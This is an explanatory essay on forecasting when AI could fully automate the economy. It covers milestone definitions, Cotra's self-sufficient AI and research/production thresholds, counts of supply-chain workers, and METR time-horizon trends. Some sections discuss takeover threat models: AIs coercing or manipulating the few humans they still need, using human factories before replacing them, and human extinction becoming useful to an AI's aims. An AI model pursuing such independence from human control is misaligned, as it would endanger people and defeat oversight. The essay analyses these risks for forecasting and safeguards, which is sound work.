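# Full Automation of the Economy by AI: When Human Labour Would Stop Being Necessary

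## What full automation means and which milestone to forecast

An economy is fully automated when machines can do every task in production at least as well and as cheaply as people, even if people still choose to do some of those tasks. No economy has come near this. Machines took over most spinning, weaving and threshing long ago, and people moved on to work that machines could not do. Artificial intelligence (AI) might end this pattern, because software that can learn nearly any mental task, combined with robots that can do nearly any manual one, could also take on the new work.

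The date matters for several reasons. Labour ministries need to know how long wages will go on supporting most households. Economists want to know whether output could grow several times faster once labour stops being scarce. Researchers who study the risks of AI worry that an AI with aims of its own would lose a practical reason to keep people alive and cooperative once it could manage without them. Today's AI systems would soon stop without the people who run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts.

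Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions. Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she warns people who expect powerful AI within a few years that changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

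The usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), makes this worse. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, reports that the term at first covered physical jobs such as fixing a car, and that most of the field narrowed it when robotics fell behind. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, points out in *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point* that AI is very good at some tasks and poor at neighbouring ones, so definitions that once seemed likely to be met together may now be met years apart. She recommends naming the specific milestone and saying why it would change things.

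Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in an essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They call it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone at all, because the effects of AI will depend on its slow spread through the economy. This objection is strong against milestones defined only by what AI can do, but weaker against those that also include what machines are actually doing.

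### Machines that help and machines that replace

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks. Supplying bread, for example, requires ploughing, sowing, harvesting, milling, baking and delivery. A machine can make a worker faster at one of these tasks, or it can do the task with no worker present. Both raise output per worker, so productivity figures alone are not enough to distinguish them. If the workers left, only the tasks that machines can do without them would still get done.

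Cotra uses farming as an example. Without tractors and weeders, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. But if nobody could do any farm work, output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000, because machinery has made farmers much more productive but still can't produce a harvest without them.

A process can therefore be almost wholly automatic and still depend completely on people. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a cheap factory robot that does most of a job if a person brings it the box of parts. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), an interview with both of them, Lee says he expects machines will normally take over 95% to 99% of a job, while firms hire people for the rest and expand the whole operation. Carrying the parts is then a *bottleneck task*, one that machines cannot yet do and that limits output no matter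 how much the factory has of everything else.

How tight the limit is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output. For example, a bakery with a hundred ovens and one baker gains little from another oven.

### What AI can do and what it is doing

*Capability* is what an AI system or robot could do if somebody put it to work. *Deployment* is the work that machines are doing in workplaces, which also requires wiring, permits and spare parts.

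For software, the step from one to the other can be short, since a company can run as many copies of a program as its computers allow. Robots would take longer. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Demand would be nearly unlimited, but factories would still have to make the robots one by one. Lee gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well when Lee saw them on a university campus six years before the interview. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects the reasons are repairs, remaining human labour and thin profit margins.

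Some AI skills develop only through use, so capability does not always come before adoption. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which have to encounter failures on real roads before they can learn from them. That takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The writer Tom Reed, quoted by ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff*, argues more broadly that in most fields outside programming, the data that would produce superhuman AI will appear only once AI is at work throughout the economy. If Reed is right, a forecaster cannot date the capability first and then add a few years for its spread, because slow spread would also delay the capability.

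As of December 2026, AI is much further along in mental work than in manual work. METR found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that automation by AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

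### Five things that "AI no longer needs people" can mean

The weakest version of full automation is that AI can do all *remote work*, meaning work that a person can do entirely through a computer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls systems at this level Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Such systems are better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. An economy with TED-AI could still need as many plumbers and miners as it has today, and might need more if faster design work left more things to build.

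Full automation also includes physical tasks and sets a condition on cost, so a robot that can rewire a house for ten times an electrician's fee does not qualify. The definition is still about what machines can do, so an economy could meet it before factories had built most of the robots. Erdil gives separate dates for the arrival of AI more competent than any human expert and for full automation.

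Another possible milestone is the actual replacement of workers, which would show up in firms' payrolls. Replacement can lag behind capability for years while firms rebuild their processes, and it may never be complete if some customers still prefer a human waiter or priest.

Wages could also fall below subsistence, the level at which pay covers food and shelter. If a machine does an hour of somebody's work for 50 cents, an employer who cares only about cost will pay a person no more than 50 cents for the same hour, even if staying alive costs more. People might still have a *comparative advantage* in some job, meaning that they give up less of other things to do it than the machines would, even if they are worse than the machines at everything. That makes hiring them worthwhile at some wage, but the wage may be too low to live on. People who own land or shares, or who receive public support,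 could still live well, so a forecast that wages will collapse is not a forecast of mass poverty.

*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026) argues that AI companies could buy energy, sell work to one another and use the proceeds to grow, all without human customers. It rejects as a fallacy the common claim that firms will always need people to buy their goods, because firms sell things in order to get other things. Lions, for example, would gladly eat a farmer's surplus but offer nothing in return. This shows that such an economy is possible, but whether anyone would build or permit one is a political question.

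The last meaning is survival, where a population of AI systems could carry on without any people. This could come before or after full automation. It could come first because such a population would have no use for nurses, hairdressers or divorce lawyers, so machines could be very bad at those jobs and still survive. They could also be slower and more expensive than people at mining or repair, as long as they managed it. Full automation would come first if machines could match people at every task but companies had not yet installed them in the mines and power stations that keep computers running.

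### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a January post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, uses AI's ability to survive without humans as a forecasting target. It defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with its chips, power, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At a minimum, the AIs would have to keep themselves running, which is already a great deal of work because machines wear out. On hardware like today's, they would have to operate large numbers of robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings around them.

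The AI population would also have to copy itself. At first it could grow without building anything, by distilling itself into smaller models or making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, it would need more hardware, and Cotra traces the production of that hardware back to mining. Robots would have to mine quartz of a purity found in few deposits, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, put up buildings to house the chips and build new power sources to run them.

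The word "indefinitely" adds further requirements. As the population grew many times over, it would exhaust one source of energy or raw material after another and have to find substitutes. Its industry might heat or pollute its surroundings. It might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can knock out power grids. All this would take new science, and Cotra imagines that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines, something like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Growth would stop only at the physical limits of the Earth or of space.

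These demands are very unequal, and a forecaster should decide how much weight to give the distant ones. Nobody can check in advance whether an AI population could get through a shortage a century from now, so a more practical test is whether the AIs could replace equipment faster than it fails and do enough research to cope with the first few shortages.

The definition depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose AI systems could operate robots well enough to build and maintain power plants, but people still did that work. If the people died, the grid might fail before the AIs got robots into place, and they would then not count as self-sufficient. Cotra allows that they might find a creative solution, so their self-sufficiency would depend on whether they could build what they lacked before the existing equipment stopped running.

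Cotra thinks it is an advantage that the definition includes deployment. Once AI can handle every step of its own production, Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment to race to automate, because it would be faster and cheaper. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, partly because AI companies could buy or build the slower parts of the chain themselves. If someone expects a long delay, that is a real disagreement about the world, which a definition without deployment would hide. The argument is most convincing for research laboratories and chip design, where automation is already under way. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, asked about the many suppliers further upstream, where there is less reason to automate any particular process. Cotra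 answered that general-purpose robots would cover them, so the two-year estimate depends on such robots existing.

Cotra also doesn't expect anyone to be able to identify the exact day the milestone is reached. There will likely be an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are in use, and people still do occasional tasks. Nobody would know how hard those last people would be to replace, because nobody would try removing them.

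Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had offered a similar idea as a definition of AGI in late 2024. In a post on X that Coinlive reported, he described an AI powerful enough to continue civilisation by itself if all humans vanished and it had been loaded into a robot body. He conceded that this would be very hard to measure. The main difference from Cotra is that Buterin considers only the AI's ability. He assumes the AI has a robot body, whereas Cotra counts only the robots, factories and power plants that exist at the time.

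### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no property of a whole population of AIs. To track progress within one sector, Cotra compares how much output would fall without the humans with how much it would fall without the AIs.

- *Adequacy*: output no longer falls to zero without humans. The machines may only limp along.
- *Parity*: losing the AIs slows progress more than losing the humans. People may still be better at many of the subtasks.
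- *Supremacy*: output rises when the humans leave.

Chess has reached supremacy. A person paired with a chess program can hold a draw against another program by accepting every suggestion from their own, but anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would leave the person out. Cotra writes that a sector at this point gains nothing by paying for the food its human workers need to stay alive. Supremacy in every sector would therefore push wages below subsistence, except in jobs where the customer wants a human being. Buterin reserves the term "superintelligence" for much the same condition, in which human involvement adds nothing to productivity.

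An invented sector makes the arithmetic plain. At each of three dates it produces 100 units with humans and AIs together.

| Date | Output without humans | Output without AIs | Loss from removing humans | Loss from removing AIs | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 | 40 | 95% | 60% | Adequacy |
| 2034 | 70 | 20 | 30% | 80% | Parity |
| 2038 | 104 | 10 | −4% (a gain) | 90% | Supremacy |

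In 2030 the AIs can produce something on their own, so the sector has passed adequacy, but losing the people would still be catastrophic. By 2034 the AIs alone can produce more than the people alone, and by 2038 the AIs can produce more without the people than with them.

The two losses add up to 155% in 2030, 110% in 2034 and 86% in 2038. They don't have to add up to 100%. If joint output is 100 units, and the AIs alone produce *a* units and the humans alone produce *h*, the losses are 100 − *a* and 100 − *h*, which add up to 200 − (*a* + *h*). That equals 100 only if the two groups' separate outputs add up to their joint output. In 2030 the separate outputs add up to just 45 units. The other 55 are produced only when people and AIs work together, so both losses include them. Farming today is an extreme case, with one loss of 100% and another of more than 90%. In 2038 the separate outputs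 add up to 114 units, more than the groups produce together, so the losses add up to less than 100%.

The algebra also gives a shorter definition of parity as the point where the AIs alone outproduce the humans alone. This is close to the milestone that Lifland and colleagues call the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which they place roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AIs than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. SAR is somewhat harder to reach than parity because the AIs are compared with the world's best researchers rather than the company's own staff.

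Evidence that AI speeds people up helps show how much progress would slow without the AIs, but not how much it would slow without the humans. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's study that progress at Anthropic is now about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be because of AI. Removing the AIs would then cut the current pace by about 41% (1 − 1/1.7), and probably by more, since researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. In April 2026 Cotra guessed that giant teams of AI agents working without people would get stuck and bring AI research to a halt within weeks, though Cotra would not have been greatly surprised to learn that AI research had already passed adequacy. It is hard to tell whether it has, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that were barely adequate at it.

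As "within weeks" suggests, the forecaster also has to fix the length of the test in advance. A factory with full warehouses can keep shipping for a while after its last worker leaves, so the test means little unless it runs long enough to use up the stocks.

### The six milestones for AI research and AI production

Any sector can pass the three thresholds, but Cotra expects two sectors, AI research and AI production, to determine how quickly the others do. AI production covers the *AI supply chain*, which is everything needed to make and run AI systems, from mines and chip factories to power plants, data centres and repair crews. The three thresholds in these two sectors make six milestones.

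In the full post at Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how the milestones connect, starting with research. At AI research parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI, instead of today's thousands. Cotra expects the resulting acceleration to lead quickly to AI research supremacy. The AIs developed this way could probably learn new skills, such as controlling robots, mining ore and running a chip factory, from far less data than current systems need. Reaching AI production adequacy, parity and supremacy would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate.

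Most of the uncertainty is in the step from research to production. That step depends on AIs that excel at research learning physical trades quickly, and if Reed is right that the necessary data come only from deployment, they could not do so from inside a data centre. Even if the step is "mainly a matter of" rollout, that rollout includes a very large amount of construction.

Of the six, AI production adequacy is the closest to self-sufficient AI, but it requires only that output without people be above zero, while self-sufficiency requires production to replace hardware faster than it wears out. Suppose that a fifth of all chips fail each year and that factories without people could replace only a twentieth of the total. AI production would be adequate, but the AI population would still shrink.

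AI production supremacy lies far beyond either. Cotra argues that because the supply chain requires such a range of physical and scientific skills, AIs that ran it better without people would also do better without them in practically any physical contest with a measurable result, from launching a rocket to generating power. By then, she argues, every country would rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

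### Which milestone suits which purpose

A usable forecast states which sector it covers, whether it concerns capability or deployment, at what cost machines must do the work, and how long output must hold up without human workers. Forecasters who first agree on these points will often find that they disagree less than they thought, or about something else.

For labour policy, the milestones to forecast are when firms will replace workers and when wages will fall in each occupation. The date when AI can do all remote work is a useful early warning for office jobs. Self-sufficient AI is a poor guide, because millions of people could lose their livelihoods long before machines could supply their own raw materials, such as quartz. A minister designing taxes and benefits should separately consider the case where wages fall below subsistence, because retraining would no longer help.

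To forecast growth, we need to know the date from which adding machines alone can expand output rapidly. Full automation removes labour as a limit on output, and parity in AI production would be an earlier sign that labour is becoming less of a limit. Adequacy comes too soon to be of much use, because the sector in the table could run on machines alone in 2030 but only at a twentieth of its normal output, and no owner would choose to do that. A growth forecast also needs the date by which factories have built many capable robots, since the robots add little to output until then.

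Self-sufficient AI is a useful milestone for assessing the risk of an AI takeover because it marks the point from which human extinction could serve an AI's aims. Before then, AIs that killed every human would also be destroying themselves. However, the milestone comes late as a warning of takeover in general, because AIs could manipulate or coerce people into working for them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could hold lasting control of the world while people still did key physical tasks. A commenter in the online discussion *The three AI pills* adds that AIs might also imprudently destroy humanity and then collapse themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, separately from visible takeover and from extinction.

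Forecasts of takeover should therefore also cover weaker milestones, such as how few people the AIs would still need and whether *AI-directed human labour*, physical work done by people following an AI's instructions, could replace trained specialists. Cotra expects one or more of these to matter more directly to policymakers than self-sufficiency, and warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before introducing safeguards. Self-sufficiency is still a useful concept because an AI trying to take control would have to move towards supplying its own power, chips and repairs, and people can watch for those moves now.

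## Counting the people that AI systems still depend on

In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She also describes a research project that would count them.

The project's researchers first list the links in the AI supply chain and record what people and machines do at each one. Cotra's examples are the chip factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC and the steps of producing power. The researchers then estimate how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs", and repeat the exercise over the years to see how fast the number of people still needed falls.

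The number of people needed depends on the size of the AI population. Cotra has millions of AIs in mind. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million advanced AI agents at once. One million of those agents would need 0.6% to 3% of that memory, and therefore far fewer replacement chips. The number of people would fall by less, because a chip factory needs someone who understands each type of machine, however few wafers the factory makes.

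### Quartz, wafers and chips

Chip factories print circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Manufacturers melt the silicon for these wafers in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, much of it from the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Kay's *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass* reports that two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corporation, supply about 80% of semiconductor-grade quartz. The closure of the Altapass plant eliminated only 20 to 30 jobs. Sibelco has just over 5,000 employees, but they work in more than 30 countries and many produce other minerals.

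Few people work at this link, but they depend on many others. Both companies shut down for Hurricane Helene in 2024, and the Associated Press reported in *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024) that power cuts had left some Sibelco employees unreachable. Sibelco later restarted production. A count made in an ordinary week would miss the line crews and road builders who make such a restart possible.

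Metals come from many more places. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a public map of the AI supply chain, covers 13 countries and more than 60 companies. A newer version marks about 400 sites and features places such as the mining areas of Carajás in Brazil, Bayan Obo in China and Kolwezi in the Democratic Republic of Congo. To turn the map into a headcount, researchers would need staff figures for every site.

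The figures for chip fabrication are much better. TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025: 9,582 managers, 44,690 professionals, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerks, and 24,917 technicians. Automated systems already carry wafers around the factories, software schedules the machines' work, and AI checks for defects and failing equipment. Lee supposes that most routine work is already automatic and people are there largely because machines sometimes need fixing.

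TSMC's total overstates the number of people AI depends on, because the company made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, including chips for phones and cars. But it also leaves out contractors, such as the more than 1,800 outside security staff, and everyone who works for TSMC's suppliers. The annual report lists 25 major suppliers of wafers, chemicals, gases and other materials only as Company A to Company Y, so outsiders can't look up how many people they employ.

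The machines that print the circuits come from the Dutch company ASML. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and the equivalent of more than 44,000 full-time employees. One of the most important suppliers is the German optics company ZEISS, which calls itself a strategic partner of ASML. ZEISS (2026) reports more than 47,400 employees, but that total includes the people who make spectacle lenses and surgical equipment.

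### Power, data centres and transport

Most of the large published figures for data centre labour are for construction. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* that the country will need 140,000 electricians, pipefitters, welders and other construction workers by 2030 to build AI infrastructure. OpenAI's own plans would require workers equal to 20% of the current US skilled trades workforce over five years, according to an analysis the company commissioned, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI: US Needs More Construction Workers, Electricians*.

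Existing data centres could keep running without most of those people. Growing the AI population is what makes these workers matter, so researchers need separate counts of the people required to maintain the present systems and to expand them.

Power lines need people in both cases. The consultancy PwC, in *The real risk to the AI economy*, puts the average age of US line workers at 52 and says a full apprenticeship takes four years. Replacing a lost crew with new recruits would take years, even with plenty of applicants. Line workers also maintain the electricity supply to homes and hospitals, and the crews of the ships and lorries that carry chip-making equipment also carry other goods. Anyone counting the people AI depends on has to decide how many of these workers to include.

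| Link | Number of people | Kind of figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Over 5,000 (Sibelco) | Company count | Includes other minerals, omits The Quartz Corporation |
| Chip fabrication | 90,557 (TSMC) | Company count | Includes chips for other uses, omits contractors and other chip makers |
| Lithography machines | Over 44,000 (ASML) | Company count, in full-time equivalents | Omits the staff of 5,100 suppliers |
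| Lithography optics | Over 47,400 (ZEISS) | Company count | Includes unrelated products |
| US data centre construction | 140,000 by 2030 (CSIS) | Forecast | Covers building, not operation |
| The whole chain today | Tens of millions (Cotra) | Guess | Has no breakdown by link |

The four company counts add up to about 187,000, less than 2% of ten million. Cotra's guess could still be right, because the chain also includes other chip makers, miners, power workers, hauliers and thousands of smaller suppliers. But almost all of the ten million would have to work in parts of the chain that the company counts don't cover.

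### Where the chain ends

ASML's 5,100 suppliers have suppliers too, and the chain eventually reaches the farmers who feed the technicians. Collier said in the interview that it seemed very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy.

Economists deal with such chains using *input-output tables*, in which governments record how much each industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the tables to work out how quickly an economy's machines and buildings could reproduce themselves, and Epoch AI has traced chips through them to estimate the damage from a disruption in Taiwan. Researchers could use the same tables to count jobs. If every job required half a job at its direct suppliers, which required a quarter of a job at theirs, and so on, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 jobs. Although the chain never ends, its later links add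 so little that researchers can leave them out.

Input-output tables assign jobs in proportion to sales, but they don't show which workers are indispensable. For example, a copper mine with 1,000 workers might sell 5% of its copper to the AI supply chain. An input-output calculation would assign 50 of its workers to AI. If the mine lost the other 950, it would probably close, because even a small output requires people to run the pumps, crushers and trucks. It might actually need 300 workers to produce that 5%. The calculation would also include workers at the mine's advertising agency, which the mine could do without. The tables are therefore useful for finding the links in the supply chain, but someone who knows each link has to judge how many people it could lose.

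As long as the chain needs a human technician, it also needs some of the work of the farmer, baker and doctor who support that technician. A robot that replaced the technician would remove the need for their work too, so the total number of people needed could fall faster than the number of technicians.

### How much of itself a system can make

Engineers faced the same question in 1980, when a NASA summer study considered sending a 100-ton factory to the Moon to build copies of itself. Its report, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), uses the term *closure* for a system's ability to supply everything it needs to reproduce. A closed system can make enough of every part fast enough, generate enough energy, and control every process without outside help. A factory that made all its parts but took instructions from operators on Earth would not be closed.

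In practice, closure is usually partial. The study cites estimates that space factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed, with Earth supplying the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The estimates were for factories that would make other products rather than copies of themselves.

Percentages by weight also make the task look easier than it is. A kilogram of chips counts the same as a kilogram of steel, although making the chips requires TSMC, ASML and their suppliers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a plan for lunar industry that has six generations of equipment, and only the last makes all its electronics locally. An AI supply chain could not leave chips until last, because its purpose is to run AI on them.

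At 99% closure, outsiders would have to supply only 1% of the weight of whatever the lunar factory built. In the study's simplest growth model, each 100-ton factory builds one copy of itself a year.

| Working year | Number of factories | Output, tons a year | Parts from outside, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 512 | 51,200 | 512 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 52,428,800 | 524,288 |

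The outside share stays at 1%, but the amount doubles every year. If it took 100 people to make a ton of these parts each year, the system would depend on 100 people in the first year, 51,200 in the tenth and 52 million in the twentieth.

If the outsiders could not expand, the rate of factory construction would eventually stop growing. With closure *c* and an outside supply of *S* tons a year, the system can build at most *S*/(1 − *c*) tons a year. At 99% closure, one ton of outside supply a year allows 100 tons of construction, or one new factory a year, however many factories already exist. At 99.9%, the limit rises to 1,000 tons. This tenfold increase amounts to only about 3.3 more doublings of the construction rate, and only full closure removes the limit.

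Stored parts would last much longer for a system that only maintained itself than for one that grew. If a factory used one ton of parts a year, a stock of 1,000 tons could supply it for a thousand years, provided the parts didn't deteriorate. If that one factory became two and the number kept doubling annually, the same stock would last almost ten years. An AI population could thus survive for a long time without full closure, but could not meet Cotra's condition of copying itself indefinitely.

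Raising closure from 99% to 100% takes more than a few extra machines, because each new machine has parts of its own. According to the NASA study, the list of parts eventually closes if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. Otherwise it grows for ever. Human industry as a whole evidently closes, since people and their machines make all the machines there are. The study left open how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, but suggested simplifying the parts. AIs could likewise redesign their hardware to need fewer materials, so that they would not have to automate all of today's supply chain.

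### The last few per cent

Cotra and Lee disagree most about how many people would still be needed once machines did nearly everything. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of humans, who would do odd jobs, as workers in almost fully automated factories do now. Lee thinks an AI would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, even if it told them exactly what to do.

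Lee's argument is mainly about geography. Someone has to be on site for any work that robots can't do. People replace fibre-optic cables on telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect them, cut timber and repair mines. If the supply chain needs a mineral from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and a person in Taiwan can't fill in. Lee admits not knowing whether AI systems depend on millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

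The disagreement depends on whether the remaining work requires people to be on hand in many separate places. If machines took over 99% of the work of ten million people, the rest would amount to 100,000 full-time jobs. But if that work were spread over a million places that each needed somebody present day and night, the chain would need 4.2 million people, because staffing one post for all 168 hours of a week takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Most of them would spend their shifts waiting. If crews could travel and each post covered a hundred places, most of the waiting would disappear and the number of people needed would fall back to about 100,000.

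For the number of people needed to fall to thousands, as Cotra suggests, machines would have to do at least 99.9% of the work, and nearly every site would have to be able to wait for a travelling crew. Staffing one post around the clock at each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers would alone take about 21,000 people. Many of those suppliers could surely close for weeks without harm, but nobody can say how many without checking. Researchers making Cotra's map should therefore record how long each link can stand idle, as well as how many people work there.

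Lee also argues that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them, so the last thousand people would be fairly easy to do without. If Lee is right, an AI civilisation that needed only thousands of people would be close to self-sufficiency, even if its robots were unreliable.

Others doubt that AIs would need to reproduce the supply chain at all. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* argues that an AI could use human computers and factories until it developed something better. For example, it could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. The existing equipment would still need maintenance, and the number of people required would depend on how quickly the AI could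 build the replacement.

### Know-how that no manual records

Lee thinks people will also be hard to replace because much of what workers know is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that no manual records. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

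AIs in that position might not have decades. If a fifth of the surviving chips failed every year, about half would be left after three years and about 1% after twenty.

Cotra had two replies. The first was that companies would already have trained AI on the workers' know-how, because automating their jobs is profitable. Lee wondered how profitable it would be, since a factory might save some salaries without producing chips any faster. Cotra answered that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make, so the profit would come from opening more factories. Collier added that American efforts to bring chip-making home face a shortage of people with the right training. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that a lack of expertise that is hard to write down might be limiting their construction.

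TSMC's report contains some evidence for both sides. The company says it is turning years of manufacturing experience into standardised software processes, and its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, about seven for every current employee. A registered trade secret is no longer wholly tacit, so an AI could learn it. But TSMC's training policy assigns 70% of learning to experience on the job, 20% to feedback and guidance, and only 10% to formal instruction. The company also sent its experts to suppliers' factories to teach quality control in person. The 70% is a rule for designing training and doesn't measure how much of the knowledge is tacit, but it suggests that manuals would be a poor substitute for the staff.

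Cotra's second reply is that future AIs may learn new tasks so quickly that they don't need the know-how in advance. Faced with an unfamiliar fault, they would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This would help with faults too rare to come up often in training. But each experiment would still take as long as the machines needed to run it, and the AIs would need enough working chips to last until they succeeded.

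The first reply is stronger if automation is gradual. Lee's thought experiment removes everybody at once, whereas companies that replace workers over several years can record what each one does and call them back when something goes wrong. The thought experiment applies better to a sudden catastrophe, or to small suppliers that never had a reason to record anything.

### Tracking the number

Company headcounts alone are a poor measure of progress towards automation. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that ASML's cuts are part of a reorganisation of its technology and IT departments, so they don't necessarily mean that machines have taken over the work. TSMC's workforce grew by 8% in 2025 while its revenue grew by 32%. Higher prices and more valuable chips could explain much of the difference, so revenue per worker doesn't show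 how many fewer people the factories could run with either.

A better indicator would fix the AI population and the length of the test, then estimate the smallest human workforce that could sustain that population for that long. Epoch AI has proposed something similar for AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. For physical work, factories could record how often a person has to step in, how long the machines can wait for that person, and whether anyone else could do the job.

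Cotra would want to know whether AI systems still needed a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, partly because a small enough group might be open to coercion. Extrapolating a fall in that number to zero would be risky, though. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% then proved very hard. The number of people needed might likewise fall quickly while specialised machines take over the common tasks, and then hardly change for years.

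## Estimating when AI can do all work done at a computer

AI will probably take over remote work before mining or repair, because software needs no machinery beyond the chips it runs on. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, and Erdil (2025) estimates in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that such work pays roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide.

Forecasters have used three methods to estimate when AI will be able to do all work done at a computer. They extend trends in measured performance, calculate when companies will have enough computing power, or estimate how long AI's remaining weaknesses will last. These methods give very different answers, and each is prone to its own kind of error.

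### METR's time horizon

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's *time horizon*, which measures an AI's ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time people need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

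The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six tries at each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

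chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *k* is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours. The AI would then have an 80% chance of completing a ten-hour task, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, but an employer who wants to leave an AI unsupervised would care about them most.

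METR (2026) calculated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

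A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes 5.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, AI would get there in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the older pace of seven months, it would take until early 2030. Choosing between these paces means judging whether the recent one will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models may have raised the pace for good or caused a single jump.

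Measurement errors matter less than one might expect. Human times are uncertain, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the version it released in January 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace.

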